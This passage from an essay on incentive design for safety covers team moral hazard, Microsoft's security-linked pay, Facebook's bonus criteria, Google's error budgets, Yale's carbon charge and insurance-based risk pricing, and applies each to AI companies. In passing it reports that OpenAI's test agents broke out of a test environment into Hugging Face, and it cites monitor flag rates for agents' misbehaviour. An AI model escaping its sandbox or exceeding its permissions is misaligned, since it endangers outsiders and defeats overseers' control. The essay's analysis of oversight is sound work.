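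Changing the shares doesn't solve this if they must add up to exactly what the team produced, a condition Border calls budget balance in *Moral hazard in teams*. Holmstrom's remedy is to drop the condition. An employer could pay each researcher $4,000 if the team's result shows that everyone did the work, and pay nobody otherwise. Skipping the logs would then save a researcher $1,000 and cost them $4,000. The scheme needs someone outside the team to keep the forfeited money, because the members would otherwise share it among themselves.

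Holmstrom's scheme, which punishes the whole team after a bad result, is less reliable when luck affects the result. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it does not generally work if the members dislike risk. He found that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one, can work in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget. An AI company could hardly use one, because researchers who expected to lose their bonuses over an incident would have a strong reason to keep it quiet. Holmstrom's scheme has the same problem.

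### Accidents that take several mistakes

Most serious risks in AI research come from a team's combined work. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face only because the test environment had a way out, someone left safeguards off, and the people who saw the warnings let the test continue.

Suppose an accident that would cost $200 million happens only if three separate protections fail, each run by a different person and each with a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance of an accident is then 1 in 1,000. Someone who halves the failure rate of their own protection saves an expected $100,000. If the other two each fail 1 time in 100, the same improvement saves $1,000. A researcher who trusts colleagues to catch mistakes therefore has a good reason to be less careful, but if all three reason this way, an accident becomes more likely.

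Dividing the blame is also awkward. Any one of the three people could have prevented the accident, so each is in a sense responsible for all of it. If the company splits a $3 million penalty equally, each person has only a third of the incentive the full penalty would give. To give everyone the full incentive, the company would have to charge each of them $3 million, which almost nobody could pay.

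This is a reason to tie individual rewards to precautions that one person controls, such as checking the network settings, rather than to a shared accident record. Such rewards do not address the incentives of the executive who sets the launch date.

### Microsoft puts security into everybody's review

Microsoft tried to influence both executives and ordinary employees. After a series of break-ins, a US government review board called the company's security culture "inadequate", according to Computing's *Microsoft vows to overhaul security, tie executive pay to performance*. In *Security above all else* (May 2024), Microsoft promised to put security ahead of all other features and to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress against security plans and milestones.

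Microsoft later said that one-third of the "individual performance" portion of executives' bonuses would depend on a review of their security work by the board's compensation committee, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*. The committee would take an independent third party's opinion into account, which is useful because directors may not want to mark down executives they work with.

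Even so, one-third of one portion of a bonus can be a small part of an executive's pay. For the year before these terms applied, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures. The board paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, but his total pay still rose to $79.1 million, most of it in stock, according to the company's 2024 proxy statement.

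For everyone else, Microsoft made security a "core priority" in performance reviews, which managers hold two or three times a year. Failing to be proactive could affect promotions and pay rises, according to Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo*. The company did not tell GeekWire how much pay would depend on security. Because each employee was assessed on their own actions, free-riding should have been less of a problem than with a shared bonus. But employees might write a sentence about security for each review without changing how they worked. Kathleen Hogan, the chief people officer, seems to have foreseen this, since her memo warned staff not to treat security as a "check-the-box compliance exercise".

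In April 2025 Microsoft said it was close to completing five of its 28 security objectives and had made significant progress on another 11, according to CIO Dive. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly there and 12 as having made significant progress. The number of objectives at least nearly complete rose from five to six in those 15 months, although Microsoft may have made some objectives harder in the meantime.

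The detailed figures are more impressive. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in protection covered 99.97% of the company's user-device pairs, and that the company had removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. *Securing our future* (2025) also reports that engineers' attitudes to security had improved by nine points.

All of these figures come from Microsoft, and most are process measures, so they don't show whether fewer attackers got in. An outside specialist wrote in Practical 365's *Practical Protection* that it was difficult to tell from the outside whether the programme was working. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that its first patch had not fully fixed. This doesn't prove that the programme failed, since there might have been more attacks without it. Microsoft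 also introduced training, new security managers and stricter engineering defaults at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much of any improvement came from pay.

Microsoft soon changed the part that applied to ordinary employees. In late 2025 it removed the compulsory review questions about diversity and security, according to Telecomlive's *Microsoft quietly make big changes to its employee performance reviews*. The core priorities became "goals", at least one of which had to concern security, according to an article carried by Digitpatrox. An anonymous employee quoted in that article had found the diversity requirement "completely insincere and performative" when it was introduced, and some staff may have felt the same about security.

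In February 2026 the chief executive still named security as a priority, along with quality, and appointed a new head of security who reports to him (Nadella, 2026, *Updates in two of our core priorities*). The July report mentions stronger "performance expectations" but gives no terms for pay. An AI company that copied the scheme could make its effect easier to judge by publishing what share of pay depended on security and by asking outsiders to test its defences before and after the scheme began.

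### Facebook's bonus for social progress

Facebook put the incentive on the whole company. In February 2019 it told its nearly 36,000 employees that their bonuses would depend partly on progress with problems such as misinformation and hate speech (Lev-Ram, 2019, *Facebook’s Employee Bonuses Now Hinge on ‘Social’ Progress*). The old formula used six factors, including growth in users and in how much they shared. The new one applied to bonuses for the first half of 2019.

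The change affected only how Facebook judged the company's performance, which was one of four things that determined an employee's bonus, according to Business Insider. The others were the employee's eligible earnings, bonus target and individual performance. The new criteria had no fixed weights, so a board committee would decide how much they counted. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, told Lev-Ram that there was no easy formula for measuring progress. He said the company tracked figures such as how many fake accounts it took down each day, but that number also rises when people create more fake accounts.

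Suppose an employee's normal bonus is $20,000, and it rises by 10% if the company does well on social issues. An engineer who holds back a feature because it would spread false stories can't count on the extra $2,000, since it depends on what 36,000 people do. But if missing the team's growth goal lowers the engineer's individual rating enough to cut the bonus by 20%, the engineer loses $4,000.

Internal documents later showed that Facebook's product measures did conflict with reducing harm. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on the documents, which Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Since 2018 Facebook had ranked posts partly by how many "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares, they were likely to produce. Facebook's own researchers found that this favoured angry and divisive posts. In 2020 staff proposed to stop giving extra weight to posts likely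 to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook had already made this change for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal note, Mark Zuckerberg would not extend the change widely if it materially reduced the interactions measure.

Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review that same year that employees' reviews and pay depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that managers resisted, including some that would have reduced engagement to protect users. Her account relies on interviews, and Facebook disputed much of this coverage. It also can't show what would have happened without the 2019 bonus. But a small, vaguely defined part of everyone's bonus seems unlikely to outweigh a precise number that each product team was trying to raise. An AI company that announced a safety bonus for all staff while judging teams on benchmark scores and launch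 dates would probably have the same problem.

### Google's budget for failures

Google puts pressure on teams without changing anybody's bonus. It sets a target for how reliably a service should work, and calls the failures that the target allows an error budget. If 99.9% of requests should succeed, the budget is 0.1% of requests. A team that has used up its budget has to stop releasing new features.

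Google Cloud describes how the pressure builds in a series of imagined cases:

1. Automatic alerts warn the reliability engineers, who keep the service running, that it may miss its target.
2. If the engineers conclude that they need help, they call in the developers who write the software.
3. If the service has used its whole budget for 30 days and nobody has found the cause, the engineers block releases and ask for more help.

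In these cases the service normally fails on 0.05% of requests, which uses half the budget. A complete outage of about 22 minutes would use the rest.

Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* measures failures over the previous four weeks and exempts the most urgent fixes from the freeze. It is meant not to punish a team but to give it "permission to focus exclusively on reliability" when the data show that reliability matters more than new features. In an AI company, a researcher who wants to spend a week on safety may have to justify the delay to colleagues. An error budget could help because the team would have agreed to the delay beforehand.

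The freeze also suits mistakes that several people made together, because the company doesn't have to divide the blame. A developer may still free-ride on colleagues' testing. But the whole team loses something it wants when the testing is poor, so members have a reason to check one another's work. These documents explain the policy but don't test whether it reduces failures.

An AI company could set a budget for its agents' misbehaviour, such as 10 serious flags per 10,000 tasks. In the replayed coding tasks described earlier, the monitor raised about 13 per 10,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 6 for GPT-6 Astra. Under that budget, the company would have had to restrict Sol until its developers improved it, but could have kept using Astra as before. As with the alarm drills, the developers should not control the monitor's settings.

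The approach is unsuitable for disasters. A search engine can fail on one request in a thousand without users minding much, but even one break-in at another company would be unacceptable, and counting it against a team's budget would come too late to prevent the harm. An AI company would therefore have to budget for near misses and for lapses in its precautions, such as hours in which a test ran without monitoring. It would also need executives who kept to the freeze when a launch was due.

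### Charging buildings for their carbon

Yale University tried making parts of the organisation pay for harm to outsiders. A department has little reason to care about the carbon dioxide emitted by heating its laboratories, especially if the university pays for the energy. Yale randomly assigned 20 buildings to different schemes for six months, in an experiment that Kenneth Gillingham, Stefano Carattini and Daniel Esty described in Nature in 2017. Some buildings only received information about their emissions. Others were charged $40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, with different rules for returning the money.

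The buildings that faced a charge saved more energy than those that did not. But each group had only a few buildings, so one department's move or a broken boiler could have changed the averages a good deal. The pilot is therefore better evidence that such a charge is practical than of how much energy it saves. In July 2017 Yale extended a $40 charge to 259 buildings, according to the Yale Daily News.

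The campus-wide charge is revenue-neutral, meaning that Yale returns all the money to its own units. Each unit pays or receives money depending on how its change in emissions compares with the change for Yale as a whole. Suppose a building used to emit 1,000 tonnes a year and emissions across Yale have fallen by 5%, which makes the building's benchmark 950 tonnes. If the building now emits 900 tonnes, it is 50 tonnes below the benchmark and receives $2,000. If it still emits 1,000, it pays $2,000. Emitting the extra 100 tonnes therefore leaves the building $4,000 worse off, so each tonne still costs it $40.

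Yale's payments add up to zero, but the buildings have little opportunity to free-ride because each has its own meter. The free-riding problem Holmstrom described arises when an employer can see only the total. It returns inside a building, because a professor who leaves equipment running all night doesn't personally pay the charge.

An equivalent charge for AI risk would need a substitute for the tonne. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever building emits it, whereas an hour of an AI agent's work could be harmless or disastrous. The company would have to estimate how likely each kind of experiment was to harm outsiders and how bad the harm could be, then charge for features it could record. These might include how many agents ran, how capable they were, whether they could reach the internet and which safeguards were on.

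For example, the company could charge $1 for each hour an agent ran with its safeguards off and 10 cents for each hour with them on. A test of 1,200 agents over three days would cost $86,400 without safeguards and $8,640 with them. A team that could get nearly the same answer from 100 agents without safeguards would pay $7,200, so it would have a reason to redesign the test.

The charge could also discourage tests that make AI safer. Exempting safety tests would be a mistake, because OpenAI was measuring a danger when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company could give safety teams a larger budget to cover the expected charge, and let them keep whatever they saved by running safer tests. It could also charge them in computing power instead of money.

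The prices would be rough guesses and would miss any danger nobody thought to list. Even a rough price could improve on the present one, which is often zero. But the company would have to base the price on the harm to outsiders, and it has a reason to set it too low because its own losses would be smaller than society's.

### Making the company care

Someone outside the company can supply the motive it lacks. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of such a culture include incentives and independence for the staff who assess and reduce severe risks, to "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking" and encourage unbiased assessments.

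This is a fairly weak requirement. It is one example in a list, it doesn't say what the incentives should be, and it concerns the staff who manage risks more than the researchers who create them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks, and they can show they have done so by following the code. A regulator could make more use of the passage by asking each company how it pays the managers who decide on launches.

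The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press and other news organisations. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. A board committee could still help by hearing from researchers whose managers want to launch, and an auditor could check whether a safety bonus rewarded real precautions. A company that ignored either would risk its reputation but would not have to pay anyone.

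Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed the stronger measure of putting a price on a project's risk and adding it to the project's cost. Scientists would still judge which projects were worth the full cost. The paper concerns experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, which might help scientists prepare for a pandemic or might start one. It proposes pricing only the risk because the benefits of research are extremely hard to estimate when nobody knows what it will find. The chance of an accident is easier to estimate, at least roughly, from past laboratory accidents and models of how diseases spread.

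Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Its risk charge would be $200,000, so the funder would compare the project with others that cost $1.2 million. If better equipment halved the risk, the charge would fall by $100,000, and the laboratory would have a reason to spend up to that much on the equipment.

Insurers could set the price. A government would make laboratories liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, and an insurer that charged too little would lose money. Compulsory insurance matters because a university could not afford to pay for a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit alone would not make it careful enough. Alternatively, a public body could estimate the risk and collect the charge. This would also cover harm that courts could not trace to one laboratory, such as a terrorist's use of published results,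 but politicians and institutions might press the body to lower its prices.

Liability without proof of negligence would also cover accidents that several people caused. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out at Pirbright in England because of badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any one party had been negligent, so farmers, consumers and the government bore the cost. Under Farquhar and colleagues' proposal, the institution would pay regardless of who was at fault, and could then decide how to make its staff more careful.

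No insurer could cover the worst pandemics, so the law would probably have to cap liability. If the cap in the example were $1 billion, the fair premium would fall from $200,000 to $10,000, and halving the risk would save the laboratory only $5,000. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation and think regulators are essential for the most extreme risks. They also warn that insurance can make institutions less careful, because the insurer pays for the damage, unless each claim carries a large deductible.

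Premiums that rose after each reported accident or near miss would discourage reporting, just as a bonus for having few reports does, so one proposal is to forbid insurers from raising premiums for this reason. That would protect reporting but make the premium a less accurate measure of risk.

Farquhar and colleagues thought the approach might work in other fields where the main danger is an accident. AI companies are a plausible case, and they have far more money than a university department. But an insurer would have little past data on escaped AI agents, and next year's models may fail differently. If the insurer misjudged the risk by a factor of ten, the company's premium would be wrong by the same factor. The insurer would still have a reason to inspect the company's tests and charge less for better safeguards. Managers would then have a reason to pass the charge on to the teams that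 created the risk, as Yale did with its carbon charge.

### Who answers for an agent's work?

All these schemes assume that a person did the work. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the exact share is uncertain. But AI models, which have no salary to lose, are doing an increasing amount of the research.

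Replacing a team of ten people with one researcher and nine agents could reduce free-riding, because the researcher would no longer have to share a safety bonus with anyone. But the researcher would also have much more to watch. Someone who used to run one experiment a week and spend five hours on its logs would have only 15 minutes per experiment if agents ran 20 a week, even if the reward for careful reading doubled.

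A company could name one person to answer for each group of agents before the agents start work. That person would need the power to limit what the agents can access and to stop them, since penalising someone who can't control the risk only makes the job unattractive. The company would also need records that link each action to a particular agent. Microsoft sells a system that gives companies' AI agents their own managed identities and limits what they can access. A similar system could record who launched each agent and with what permissions.

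Researchers who start agents should answer for the permissions they grant them and the alarms they ignore, but not in the same way for a flaw in a model that another team trained or a monitor that a third team failed to connect. If a manager tells a researcher to supervise 50 agents when nobody could properly watch more than 10, the manager's bonus should depend on what the other 40 do.
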